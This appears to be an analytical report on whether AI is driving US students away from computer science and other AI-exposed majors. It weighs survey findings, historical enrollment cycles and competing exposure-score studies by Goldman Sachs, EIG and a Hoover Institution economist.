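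SurveyMonkey and EAB both put the share at about 10%, closer to the 13% Gallup found among bachelor's students. Allowing for false answers in Gallup's opt-in sample would narrow the gap further. One in ten looks like a safer estimate for US students than one in six, but neither SurveyMonkey nor EAB put Gallup's question to the same kind of students.

The British figures are about careers, not majors. Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI* describes a survey of 710 people by the careers service Prospects at Jisc and the Institute of Student Employers. In the survey, 13% of students had changed their career plans because of AI, up from 10% a year earlier. If the earlier sample was about the same size, chance alone could explain the 3-point rise.

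### Choosing a first major

High school students can respond to AI by choosing a different major in the first place, rather than changing majors later. EAB reports that it surveyed more than 5,000 US high school students in October and November 2025. According to eSchool News' *Nearly half of high school students now use AI in college search* (2026), 43% of students say AI will influence the career they pursue. Among first-year college students in EAB's later survey, the figure was 42%. Both figures measure whether students expect AI to influence their careers, and that influence could range from abandoning accounting to learning new software.

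A Dutch survey that asked about a specific choice found much less influence from AI. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 410 computing students at 23 high schools, vocational colleges and research universities. It asked the high school students whether they had considered studying computer science or a related subject, and whether the rise of generative AI had changed that decision. Of the 80 who answered, 79% reported no influence, 11% a positive influence and 10% a negative one.

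The percentages imply that 18 of the 80 students were still considering a computing degree, 22 no longer were, 31 were not considering one and 9 did not know. Only 8 reported a negative influence from AI, so at least 14 of the 22 who had dropped the idea did not blame AI.

However, the 79% includes students who may never have been interested in a computing degree, so AI could hardly have changed their plans. Excluding the 31 who were not considering one leaves 49 students. If all 17 who reported an influence were among those 49, AI influenced about 35% of them, encouraging and discouraging almost equal numbers.

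These results are a reason not to assume that AI is driving young people away from computing, but they come from a small group in one country. The students were at least 16 and already taking an elective informatics course, and the researchers reached them through teachers, mailing lists and social media. Alpizar-Chacon and colleagues point out that such students are probably already interested in the subject. The survey also ran in spring 2025, before any of the US polls discussed here.

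### From worry to action

The table arranges the main results from feelings to actions. The surveys asked different people, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the question measured | Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a threat to job prospects | Harvard IOP | Ages 18–29 | 59% |
| AI causes more pessimism about the job market | SurveyMonkey, May | Students | 56% |
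| AI causes anxiety | Gallup, with Walton and GSV | Ages 14–29 | 42% |
| Thought about changing major | Gallup, with Lumina | College students | 47% |
| Considered changing field, or switched | SurveyMonkey, May | Students | 39% |
| Changed major or concentration | Superhuman | Students, including graduate students | 22% |
| Changed major | Gallup, with Lumina | College students | 16% |
| Switched field | SurveyMonkey, May | Students | 10% |
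| Changed planned major | EAB | First-year students | About 10% |
| AI discouraged a choice of computing | Alpizar-Chacon and colleagues | Dutch high school students | 10% |

Comparisons within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys. In SurveyMonkey's May round, 65% of students said AI was taking away entry-level opportunities. 39% had considered changing field or had switched, and about a quarter of that group (10% of all students) had switched. In Gallup and Lumina's survey, the share who had changed is about a third of the share who had considered it. The drop is similar among the Dutch high school students, of whom 36% said they were worried about generative AI but only 10% said it had counted against choosing computing.

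Some of this drop is unsurprising, because a worried student who changes major may have to take extra courses and graduate later. Some students who were only considering a change when they answered may also have made one since.

The drop is much smaller if we count only the strongest answers. In Harvard's poll, 26% of young people called AI a major threat to their job prospects. In Gallup and Lumina's survey, 14% of students had thought "a great deal" about changing major, slightly fewer than the 16% who said they had changed. The large gap between thought and action therefore appears only when we include the 33% who had thought "a fair amount" about it.

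## How often do students change major anyway, and how have they reacted to past job-market shocks?

Before ChatGPT existed, about three in ten US students changed major within three years of starting college, so some of the students who told Gallup and Lumina they had changed because of AI would probably have changed anyway. Past job-market shocks also give some idea of how much and how quickly students' choices change when demand for graduates shifts.

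### The ordinary rate

The best national figures come from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency that followed about 25,000 people who entered college in 2011–12. According to its report *Beginning College Students Who Change Their Majors Within 3 Years of Enrollment* (2017), 28% of associate students who had declared a major changed it at least once within three years, as did about a third of bachelor's students (33%, according to Inside Higher Ed). About one student in ten changed more than once.

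The share of students who change majors depends on the major they first declared. Of those who started in mathematics, 52% changed, compared with 40% in the natural sciences, 32% in engineering, 28% in computing and 26% in health care. In Gallup's survey, technology students were about twice as likely as natural science students to have considered changing because of AI. A general tendency to change majors is a poor explanation for that difference, because computing students were less likely to change than natural science students.

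A high rate of leaving doesn't mean that a major is shrinking, because even more students may switch into it. Many students leave mathematics, but *Response to NCES data on loss of math majors*, from CBMS, an umbrella group of mathematical societies, reports that 50–60% more students graduate in the subject than enter college intending to study it.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *From Matriculation to Completion*, a newer study, measures how many graduates finished in the broad field where they started. It uses Clearinghouse records for almost two million students who began a bachelor's program in fall 2017. Among those who had earned a degree about seven years later, 82.8% of students who started in business finished in business, compared with 80.4% in engineering, 74.5% in the humanities and 64% in the natural sciences. These figures miss changes within a broad field, such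 as from history to English, so they can't show whether changing majors has become more common since the NCES study.

One of Gallup's odder results is that students who changed majors because of AI most often moved into the social sciences. In the 2017 cohort, the humanities and the social and behavioral sciences were the only broad fields with a net gain of students between entry and graduation. Students who cite AI may therefore be making a change that many others make for other reasons.

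Students who change major tend to do so early. Kent State University's *How often do students change majors?* found that 38% of students who stayed enrolled changed major during their first year. It covers students who entered the Ohio university from 2016 to 2019 and excludes those who started undecided. Aurora News-Register's *Major changes! The new norm on campus* mentions estimates of up to 70–80% from individual colleges and surveys. These are much higher than the NCES figure, which deserves more trust because it comes from a study that followed a national sample.

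The same newspaper says students change majors because they gain experience in the classroom, find new interests or rethink their career goals. Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues (2023) note in *Skills, Majors, and Jobs* that colleges may also ration places in crowded majors by requiring minimum grades, which forces some students to choose another. Of the 2017 entrants, 17.1% began in "general liberal arts", a label that many colleges seem to use for undecided students. Most of them moved to another major before graduating, but many were probably choosing a major for the first time.

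### Could AI account for 40% of all changes?

In Gallup's survey, 13% of bachelor's students said they had changed major because of AI. If 33% of bachelor's students change major for any reason, AI would account for about 40% of changes (13 ÷ 33). For associate students, the same calculation gives 68% (19 ÷ 28).

Even these high shares are probably too low. The NCES rates describe students three years after they started, but Gallup surveyed students at every stage. If the four years of a bachelor's program are equal in size and 11% of students change for the first time in each of the first three years, then in October 0% of first-year students, 11% of second-year, 22% of third-year and 33% of fourth-year students would have changed at least once, or 16.5% on average. The 13% would then be almost 80% of all students who had changed. If all the changes instead came in the first year, the average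 would be about 25%, and the 13% would be a little over half of those who had changed.

Changing major may have become much more common, which would reconcile the figures. If every AI-related change came on top of the usual ones, the share of students who had ever changed major would have risen by between a half and four-fifths. A rise that large should be easy to see in colleges' records.

It's also possible that many of these students counted AI as one of several reasons, which the question allowed. In that case, AI could be a reason for half of all changes without causing many extra ones.

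False answers could also have made the 13% too high. If 8% of respondents were careless and half of them claimed a change, the genuine share would be just under 10%. That would still be 40% to 60% of all changes under the assumptions above, so a moderate number of false answers doesn't fully explain the high figure. A looser definition may also have raised Gallup's figure, which may include some students who had only dropped a plan, while NCES counted only students who had declared a major.

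Most likely, many of these students would have changed anyway and some had not formally changed. Colleges' records could test this. If students who entered in 2022 or later change major no more often than earlier entrants did, the first explanation fails. Researchers could then match survey answers to the same records to see how many students who reported a change had made one. To measure AI's part, they would need to show students a list of reasons, like the one Gallup showed those who had considered stopping their coursework. Knowing which majors students left would also help, because AI should have raised departures most in the majors that students think it threatens.

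### Engineers and the cobweb model

Since at least the 1950s, economists have studied how students respond to demand for graduates, often by looking at engineers. Engineering suits this research because a bachelor's degree leads directly to the job and takes at least four years. The standard account is the cobweb model, which the Harvard economist Richard Freeman applied to engineering in a 1971 book and in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976).

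The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains how the engineering job market cycles between reported shortages and gluts. Demand for engineers jumps, as it did when the United States founded NASA in 1958. Colleges can't produce more engineers immediately, so pay rises sharply and employers complain of a shortage. High pay attracts students, who graduate four years later at about the same time. Pay then falls, people talk of a glut and fewer students enroll, which leads to the next shortage.

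A small example with invented numbers shows the overshoot. At first there are 100,000 engineers earning $60,000. Each extra 1,000 engineers lowers pay by $500, and each extra $1,000 of pay attracts 1,000 more people into engineering, who arrive four years later. Then demand rises, so that employers will pay $24,000 more for any given number of engineers. With L for the number of engineers in thousands and W for pay in thousands of dollars:

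W now = 134 − 0.5 × L now

L four years later = 40 + W now

| Years after demand rises | Engineers | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $84,000 |
| 4 | 124,000 | $72,000 |
| 8 | 112,000 | $78,000 |
| 12 | 118,000 | $75,000 |
| Where the market settles | 116,000 | $76,000 |

The students who enrolled when pay was $84,000 graduate when pay is $72,000. Each swing is half the size of the last because 1,000 extra engineers lower pay by $500, and a $500 fall in pay deters only 500 people. If students responded more than twice as strongly to pay, the swings would grow.

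Syverson (1988) sets out the two main equations of Freeman's statistical version in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*. In the 1976 form, first-year enrollment rises with engineers' starting pay and with the previous year's enrollment, and falls as pay in other professions rises. Starting pay rises with research spending and the output of durable goods, and falls with the number of new graduates. Together, the equations imply that a large graduating class lowers starting pay, which reduces the number of students who enter engineering next.

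The 1971 version accounted for about 90% of the variation in engineering enrollment from 1948 to 1967. Syverson extended the analysis to 1986 and found that it still followed the swings closely, including the slump of the early 1970s and the peak in 1982. The number of 18-year-olds mattered much less. It was still growing in the early 1970s, when enrollment fell.

The cobweb model's weak point is its assumption that students look only at current pay. A student who noticed how many others were enrolling could foresee the glut and choose something else. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found enrollment "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects, but a model in which students partly look ahead also fit the data. An earlier version of their work, described in the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, compared several assumptions about what students expect.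 Ryoo and Rosen concluded that students look ahead, so enrollment should swing less than the cobweb model predicts.

The model also fits some majors better than others. Kuehn and Salzman attribute the cycles in engineering to its long, prescribed curriculum and to engineers' skills being hard for firms to replace, and note that most labor markets don't show such cycles. Immigration weakens the cycles because employers can hire engineers from abroad within about a year. The model also describes a single jump in demand, so if AI keeps reducing demand for some graduates year after year, students who leave those fields now won't necessarily cause a shortage later.

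### Computer science after the dot-com crash

The closest precedent for today's worries is the dot-com crash. Internet companies boomed in the late 1990s and drew students into computer science, until technology shares began to collapse in March 2000. The Computing Research Association (CRA) surveys PhD-granting departments, which produce a little under 30% of US bachelor's degrees in computer science. The table uses figures from CRA's *Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07* (2008).

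| Computer science at PhD-granting departments | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| New majors | Fall 2000 to fall 2007 | −50% (15,958 to 7,915) |
| Total undergraduate enrollment | 2001–02 to 2006–07 | −49% |
| Bachelor's degrees | 2003–04 to 2006–07 | −43% |

In the early 2000s, the number of new computer science majors fell before the number of degrees did. CRA's *CS Bachelor’s Degree Production Grows in 2004; Poised for Decline* (2005) reported that degrees were still rising although the number of new majors was already 39% below its fall 2000 level. The share of new students across all US colleges who planned to major in computer science fell even further, by more than 60% between 2000 and 2004, according to CRA's *Interest in CS as a Major Drops Among Incoming Freshmen* (2005). That report also found that this share had reliably predicted degrees four to five years later. Degrees also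 lagged during the recovery, falling another 10% in 2007–08 while CRA recorded 9.5% more new majors per department.

Students also stayed away after the jobs had come back. Stanford's *What happened during the downturn in the 2000s?* reports that hiring had returned to its pre-crash rate by 2004, but student numbers didn't rise substantially until after 2007. The article attributes this to a widespread belief that automation or cheaper workers abroad would soon eliminate programming jobs. A 2006 report from the ACM, a professional society for computing, found that the United States had more information technology jobs than at the height of the boom. In the cobweb model, students react to current pay, but many of these students seem to have reacted to a prediction that turned out to be wrong. Today's predictions about AI may still be right, because AI systems can now do much of the work that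 software in 2004 could not.

A fall in degrees does not always reflect students' preferences. In an earlier boom, annual computer science degrees nearly quadrupled between 1980 and 1986 to more than 42,000, then fell to around 25,000 for much of the 1990s. Stanford's account attributes part of that decline to departments that ran short of teachers and restricted enrollment.

Students' response to the dot-com crash also varied by place. In *Local Labor Markets and Human Capital Investments*, Weinstein found that computer science degrees fell by about 8% after the crash at research universities in areas where computer jobs were most common, but not at those in areas with few such jobs. The 8% drop is much smaller than the declines CRA reported, perhaps partly because the number of degrees kept rising for several years after the crash.

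Weinstein then tested whether students near the technology industry had just heard more about the crash. Among students who had gone to college far from home, those from around San Jose and Austin responded much like classmates from elsewhere. Weinstein concludes that students follow local demand because many expect to work nearby. The published version, Weinstein (2022), adds the shale oil and gas boom and finds effects nationwide, with larger effects in the most exposed areas.

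### Majors in recessions

Recessions affect nearly all graduates at once, so they show what students do when jobs in general become scarce. Blom, Cadena and Keys (2020), in *Investment over the Business Cycle*, used census survey data on 4.8 million US-born graduates who turned 20 between 1960 and 2013. They sorted degrees into 38 majors and tested whether each major's share of graduates rose or fell with the national unemployment rate when those graduates were 20. To separate the effects of recessions from long-run changes, they gave each major its own trend over time and analyzed men and women separately.

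When unemployment was one percentage point higher, majors' gains and losses added up to 4.2 points for women and 2.9 for men. These totals count each move twice, as a loss for one major and a gain for another, so the net shift is half as large, about 2% of women and 1.5% of men. A typical recession raises unemployment by three points, which would put about 6% of women and 4% of men in a different major.

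When unemployment rose, students moved toward harder and better-paid subjects. Each one-percentage-point increase raised the share of women graduating in engineering by about 14%, from a low base, and cut the share in early and elementary education by about 7%. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Inside Higher Ed, estimates that a three-point rise in unemployment leads students to choose majors that pay about 1.35% more on average over the long run. The effect was modest because most students didn't change their choice of major.

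These are net figures for completed degrees, and they include students who chose a different major from the start. Gallup's 13% is a gross figure for students who say they changed majors. Both could be accurate if many AI-related moves cancel out, with some students entering technology as others leave it.

In past recessions, however, computer-related majors were among the biggest gainers for women, and sociology was among the losers for both sexes. If AI is now driving students out of computing and into the social sciences, they are reacting to something more specific than a weak job market.

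### Why the response is usually slow, and why it may be faster now

In *Do completed college majors respond to changes in wages?*, Long, Goldhaber and Huntington-Klein (2015) compared degrees with pay in related occupations from 1982 to 2012. Degrees most closely followed pay from three years earlier, when the graduates were in their first year. Blom, Cadena and Keys (2017) likewise found that unemployment affects the choice of major most between the ages of 17 and 21. Changing major after that usually takes more time.

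Colleges also need time to expand popular majors. Conzelmann and colleagues used online job advertisements from 2010 to 2017 to measure employer demand for each major, giving most weight to the places where a college's graduates tend to live. A 10% rise in demand led to about 13% more degrees, and the response was larger when colleges had more years to adjust. The majors that cost most to teach did not expand measurably in that period, so a student who wants to switch from computer science to nursing may be unable to get a place.

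Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei thinks students may be reacting faster this time. Mei, quoted in *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), says past adjustments took a few years, partly because students had to see how earlier graduates fared. The "heightened salience of AI disruption" could shorten that wait, because students hear about the threat before they know anyone who has lost a job to it. Conzelmann and colleagues cite experimental evidence that information about the chance of finding a job affected students' choice of major much more than information about pay, which fits Mei's view.

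However, Huntington-Klein and Ackert (2018), in *The Changing Importance of Earnings in College Major Choice*, found that graduates' majors became less responsive to earnings between 1973 and 2013. The number of new majors also began falling within about a year of the dot-com crash, so a quick drop in enrollment after bad news about AI would not by itself be unprecedented.

The size of the preceding boom makes AI's effect harder to isolate. Levanon and Stern, in *How Changing College Majors Are Reshaping the Future Workforce*, found that computer science's share of graduates aged 22 to 24 rose by 52% between 2018 and 2023. The cobweb model would predict some decline after such a surge even without AI, because larger graduating classes compete for jobs.

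## Has enrollment moved away from the majors most exposed to AI?

Students have moved away from computer science, but not clearly from AI-exposed majors as a group. Computing enrollment fell in fall 2025, the term when Gallup surveyed students, and fell faster a year later. Enrollment in engineering and data science grew, although AI can speed up much of the work in those fields too. Studies therefore differ on whether students are avoiding AI-exposed majors, depending on which majors they count as exposed.

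### The fall in computer science

The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center (the Clearinghouse) counts US students from records that college registrars send it. According to its *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), these records cover 97% of enrollment at degree-granting colleges that take part in federal student aid. Because the counts come from records, careless survey answers can't distort them. But they leave out students who haven't declared a major. The Clearinghouse also does not interview students or collect data on their motives, as Matthew Holsapple, its senior director of research, stressed on a call covered by Higher Ed Dive.

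In fall 2025, US colleges had 16.2 million undergraduates, 1.2% more than a year earlier. But at four-year colleges, enrollment in computer and information sciences fell by 8.1% to about 606,000, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026). Ovide and Van Dam (2026), in *The hottest college major hit a wall. What happened?*, put the loss at roughly 54,000 students, the biggest one-year drop in any major discipline since at least 2020. Computer science fell from the fourth-largest undergraduate major to the sixth.

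The decline continued in spring 2026. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports drops of 8.4% at four-year colleges and 11.2% at two-year colleges. The fall and spring figures cover mostly the same students, and each compares a term with the same term a year earlier, so they can't be added to get a 16% decline.

On 29 October 2026, the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reported steeper drops of 12.4% at four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges. The table gives the change from a year earlier in each of the three reports. A dash marks figures missing from the Clearinghouse's summaries.

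| | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 | Fall 2026 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, four-year colleges | −8.1% | −8.4% | −12.4% |
| Computing, two-year colleges | – | −11.2% | −12.3% |
| Computing, graduate | −14.0% | – | −10.4% |
| Health, four-year colleges | – | +6.0% to +7.1% | +6.2% |
| Health, two-year colleges | +7.7% | +6.0% to +7.1% | +4.3% |
| All undergraduates | +1.2% | +1.3% | +0.6% |

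The latest figures are less certain than the others. Palmer and Knott (2026), in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*, report that about 46% of institutions, with nearly eight million students, had submitted data. The preliminary report follows a fixed panel of colleges that reported every year, while the final report, due in January, adjusts for missing colleges. The two methods can give quite different results. Palmer and Knott put undergraduate growth in fall 2025 at 2.4%, presumably from the preliminary series, but the final report for that term put it at 1.2%. A revision of that size would not erase a 12% drop, though the final figure could be a point or two higher or lower.

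At four-year colleges, a fall of 8.1% followed by one of 12.4% gives a two-year loss of about a fifth:

1 − (1 − 0.081) × (1 − 0.124) = 19.5%

A 12.4% drop from the 606,000 students of fall 2025 would mean about 75,000 fewer computing majors. This estimate is approximate because it combines a final figure with a preliminary one.

### Where enrollment grew

Health is the largest of the growing fields. Two-year colleges gained 59,800 health students in fall 2025, bringing total undergraduate health enrollment to 2.1 million. According to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends* (2026), four-year colleges had 1.05 million health students in spring 2026, about 61,000 more than a year earlier, and engineering added about 41,000 students. Biology and biomedical sciences gained nearly 23,000 students, or 3.7%, at four-year colleges in fall 2025.

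In spring 2026, health enrollment rose at every level and type of college for the third spring in a row. The growth therefore began before computing enrollment fell, and the Clearinghouse describes part of it as a rebound from the COVID-19 pandemic. Students who might once have chosen computer science can explain at most part of the growth.

Engineering is a closer match. Ovide and Van Dam report that the number of engineering majors rose 7.3% in fall 2025, with mechanical engineering up 11% and electrical engineering up 14%. At the University of Vermont, applications to mechanical engineering rose more than 20% over two years, while applicants to computer science fell by more than half. Michael Leamy, who chairs mechanical engineering there, and other engineers told Ovide and Van Dam that students may see the subject as more versatile, with jobs in robotics, drones and electric vehicles.

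Enrollment also grew in some hands-on programs. Higher Ed Dive reports that, in an early count for fall 2025, enrollment at two-year colleges rose 10.4% in programs for mechanics and repair technicians and 8.3% in engineering technology. The trend was less striking by spring, when enrollment grew 2.8% at two-year colleges that focus on vocational programs, compared with 5.5% at those that mainly prepare students to transfer to a four-year college.

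### Did students leave computing or choose a new name for it?

Some of the missing computer science students are probably studying similar material under another name. Data science and data analytics got their own codes in the federal list of subjects in 2020. By fall 2025, nearly 80,000 undergraduate and graduate students were enrolled in the two fields. Ovide and Van Dam put the combined number at just over 35,000, up from a few hundred in 2020, but their figure probably covers only undergraduates at four-year colleges.

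Data science gained the 35,000 students over five years, so it would be wrong to subtract them from the one-year loss of 54,000. If growth was steady, data science added about 7,000 students a year, or 13% of that loss. If half of the 35,000 arrived in the last year, they would equal about a third of the loss. Both shares assume that every new data science student would otherwise have chosen computer science, but some would surely have picked statistics, business or economics.

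Colleges have also created majors in AI, robotics and cybersecurity, some of which the Clearinghouse counts as computing. Students who choose one of these computing majors over computer science don't change the computing total, so they can't explain why it fell. The new majors could have slowed the fall by attracting students who would otherwise have studied something outside computing. In spring 2026, enrollment fell in nearly all of the most popular computing subjects, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026).

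The number of computer science majors at the University of California fell by 6% in 2025 to 12,652, about the same as in 2021, according to Government Technology. It grew only at the San Diego campus, which was also the only one with an AI major. Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster* reports that roughly a fifth of applications to San Diego's computer science department are for the AI program. This suggests AI attracts some students to computing, but San Diego may differ from the other campuses in other ways.

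Students who turn away from computer science don't necessarily choose fields less exposed to AI. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends* reports that 74 engineering students in Princeton's class of 2028 declared computer science, compared with 117 and 150 in the two previous classes. Electrical engineering, mechanical engineering, and operations research and financial engineering all overtook it. The last of these trains students in the kind of quantitative analysis that usually gets a high AI exposure score.

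### What else could explain the fall?

The slump in hiring at technology companies is the most obvious explanation other than AI for changes in enrollment. Ovide and Van Dam attribute the slump partly to overhiring during the pandemic and partly to employers wanting to do more with fewer staff. Students hear about the slump and may not care what caused it. In an interview published by KQED, Holsapple said students see both technology layoffs and the rise of AI. Enrollment counts can't separate the effects of the two, which may overlap because some employers cut staff in the expectation that AI will do the work.

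Competition among students may also be a cause. Gavin O'Malley, a first-year mechanical engineering student at Rice University, told Ovide and Van Dam that competition was "probably the largest factor" in avoiding computer science, because only the strongest computing students at O'Malley's high school were applying to study it. This reaction to a long boom fits the cobweb model.

A drop in international students explains the decline in graduate computer science enrollment well, but the undergraduate decline poorly. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that total master's enrollment in computer science fell by roughly 26%, and it lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes. But the number of international undergraduates across all subjects rose by 3.2% in fall 2025. International students made up about 13% of computer science undergraduates in the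 departments the survey covered, so their number would have had to fall by more than half to account for an 8.1% decline on its own.

Larger graduating classes also reduce enrollment. CRA followed 83 departments and programs from 2020 to 2025. In the final year, the number of new computer science majors there fell by 12.9%, from 23,712 to 20,664, while total enrollment fell by 4.1%, from 127,817 to 122,555. Computer science degrees rose by 12.8% to a record 32,266, as students who started during the boom finished. With about 3,000 fewer students starting and 3,700 more graduating, much of the decline could have happened without an unusual number of enrolled students changing major.

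Slightly more computer science students are also dropping out of college. Of the computer science bachelor's students who started in fall 2024, 85.0% were still in college the next fall, the lowest share among the ten largest fields. Engineering had the highest, at 93.1%. The computer science figure has dropped by 1.3 percentage points in two years, which is too little to explain much of the enrollment decline.

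### How a major gets an AI exposure score

To test whether students are avoiding AI, and not just computer science, researchers need to rank all majors by their exposure to it. The usual method has three steps:

1. Find out which jobs a major's graduates take, and what share of them take each job.
2. Give each job a score for how much of its work AI could do or speed up.
3. Multiply each job's score by its share of graduates, and add up the results.

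As a formula, the exposure of a major is

exposure = (share in job 1 × score of job 1) + (share in job 2 × score of job 2) + …

The answer depends heavily on the choice of score. Some scores measure how many of a job's tasks AI could speed up, and others estimate the risk that AI will replace the worker. The example below uses invented scores of both kinds, from 0 to 1.

| Job | Tasks AI could speed up | Risk of replacement |
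|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Engineer | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Manager | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Nurse | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Suppose 80% of computer science graduates become software developers and 20% become managers. On the first kind of score, the major's exposure is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

and on the second it is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

If 80% of engineering graduates become engineers and 20% become managers, engineering scores 0.66 on the first measure of exposure and 0.30 on the second. If 90% of nursing graduates become nurses and 10% become managers, nursing scores 0.32 and 0.12. Engineering is therefore close to computer science on the first measure but closer to nursing on the second. A student who switches from computer science to engineering barely reduces their exposure on the first measure but halves it on the second.

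Neither kind of score predicts how many jobs will disappear. If AI lets an engineer finish designs in half the time, employers might hire fewer engineers, or lower costs might lead them to take on more projects and hire more.

### Two analyses of the same enrollment records

In June 2026, Goldman Sachs economists led by Pierfrancesco Mei published an analysis of more than 180 majors. *20 College Majors Most Exposed To AI Job Disruption* (Durden, 2026) quotes their method. They used the American Community Survey, a government survey that Gallup also used for weighting, to identify the full-time jobs that graduates aged 21 to 30 held in 2022–2024, and scored more than 300 occupations by the risk that AI would displace workers. The majors most at risk were management and quantitative methods, computer science, and statistics and decision sciences, while pharmacy, nursing and education were among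 the safest.

Mei's team then compared these scores with the Clearinghouse's enrollment figures for four-year colleges since 2020. They found no statistically significant relationship between a major's risk and its change in enrollment before the 2024–25 academic year. In 2025–26, enrollment weakened in higher-risk majors, which Lichtenberg describes as the first statistically significant evidence that students are choosing majors in response to AI.

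The decline was concentrated in majors that lead to jobs with both high AI risk and weak recent growth. Enrollment in these majors fell by a little over 1% on average, with drops of more than 10% in computer science and in computer programming. Enrollment rose by about 3% in majors with low risk and strong job growth. Lichtenberg attributes the 3% to health care and engineering, but it is an average for the whole group. The drop in computer science is larger than the Clearinghouse's 8.1%, probably because Goldman used narrower categories than the Clearinghouse, whose figure covers all of computing.

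Goldman's comparison leaves some doubt about the role of AI because the two groups of majors differ in job growth as well as AI risk. Students who followed the job market but ignored AI would have moved in the same direction. Comparing majors with similar job growth but different AI risk would better show whether AI played a role.

Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group (EIG) used the same enrollment records in their reply to the Gallup–Lumina poll but reached almost the opposite conclusion. They sorted 39 groups of degrees into five bands by AI exposure and found that enrollment in the most exposed band was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017. They write that undergraduates are "flocking towards" these degrees. Computer science enrollment fell, but growth in other exposed degrees, such as engineering, more than made up for it.

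Their scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who assessed whether the AI model GPT-4 could cut the time each task in a job takes by at least half. A task counts fully if the model can save that much time alone and half if it needs additional software. Eckhardt and Goldschlag identified the jobs graduates take using data on workers aged 22 to 27 in 2009–2019, so that AI could not have affected the results.

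| | Goldman Sachs | EIG |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollment data | Clearinghouse, four-year colleges | Clearinghouse |
| Main comparison | Year by year, 2020 to 2025–26 | 2025 with 2017 |
| Graduates' jobs | Ages 21–30, in 2022–2024 | Ages 22–27, in 2009–2019 |
| What the score measures | Risk of displacement | Tasks that AI could speed up |
| Grouping | More than 180 majors | 39 groups of degrees |
| Engineering | Relatively low risk | Highly exposed |
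| Conclusion | Students are moving away from risk | Students are not avoiding exposed degrees |

### Why the conclusions differ

The answer depends most on whether engineering is counted as exposed to AI. Four-year colleges lost about 54,000 computing students in fall 2025 and had gained about 41,000 engineering students by spring. EIG's analysis counts both fields as exposed, so the gain in engineering offsets most of the loss in computing, and growth in business can make up the rest. Goldman's analysis counts engineering among the safer majors, so the same two changes look like students moving away from exposed majors.

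The choice of years also matters because an 8% rise since 2017 includes the last years of the computer science boom, when few students were thinking about AI's effect on jobs. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and most students who graduated in 2023 or 2024 had already picked a major by then. A comparison with 2017 can show that exposed degrees are still popular, but not how students responded to AI.

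EIG's analysis of the most recent year is much closer to Goldman's. Eckhardt and Goldschlag plotted each degree group's change in enrollment from 2024 to 2025 against its exposure. The slope of the line was −17.17, with a standard error of 8.97. If exposure runs from 0 to 1 and growth is in percent, a group scoring 0.1 higher grew about 1.7 percentage points more slowly. The 95% confidence interval is roughly

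−17.17 ± 1.96 × 8.97 = −34.8 to +0.4

The interval just includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If exposure made no difference, chance would still produce a slope at least this steep about 6% of the time. That is weak evidence of a move away from exposed degrees, but it is not evidence that there was none, because EIG's test had only 39 groups and could easily miss a modest effect.

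Goldman's larger number of majors makes such an effect easier to detect, but the 180 majors aren't independent of one another. Enrollment in computer science, programming and information technology tends to rise and fall together, so a slump in computing could produce much of the overall pattern. Removing all the computing majors would show whether the relationship holds without them.

The different periods covered by the data on graduates' jobs probably matter less. Goldman's figures could be misleading if AI had already pushed many computer science graduates into other work by 2022–2024, but Eckhardt and Goldschlag found little change in the occupations these graduates enter.

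The two analyses therefore mostly agree on what happened but describe it differently. The same records show students leaving computing and moving into engineering. The growth of data science makes it harder to believe that students are avoiding exposed majors in general, because statistics and decision sciences rank near the top of Goldman's risk list. Students seem to be reacting to news about programming jobs, and perhaps looking for degrees that will let them work with AI, rather than following any researcher's ranking of AI exposure.

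Eckhardt and Goldschlag doubted that the next year's data would show a move away from AI-exposed degrees. Computing enrollment fell more steeply in the preliminary fall 2026 count, but their prediction was about exposed degrees as a group, so its accuracy also depends on whether engineering and business kept growing.

### Evidence from course enrollment

In *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?*, Light (2026) scores fields by what students learn rather than the jobs they get. Light, an economist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, collected course descriptions and class sizes from 1,019 US colleges. Software extracted pairs of verbs and objects from the descriptions, such as "analyze data" and "write essays". Each pair's score reflects how much AI could speed up job tasks containing it, based on an earlier version of the scores that EIG used. A field's exposure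 is the average score of its pairs, with common pairs counting more.

Statistics and data science, along with computer science, had the highest exposure, followed by English and the social sciences. Engineering and business ranked lower, although EIG counts both as highly exposed. So even when the task scores are nearly the same, a field's rank can change depending on whether researchers score its courses or its graduates' jobs.

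Light then compared enrollment in more and less exposed fields at the same college, before and after ChatGPT's release. Before the release, exposure had no clear relationship with enrollment growth. By 2025–26, enrollment had fallen by about 1.5% for each standard deviation of exposure, relative to 2022–23. One standard deviation is roughly the gap in exposure between sociology and computer science. If both had 1,000 students at a college in 2022–23 and would otherwise have grown at the same rate, computer science would have about 15 fewer students than sociology in 2025–26.

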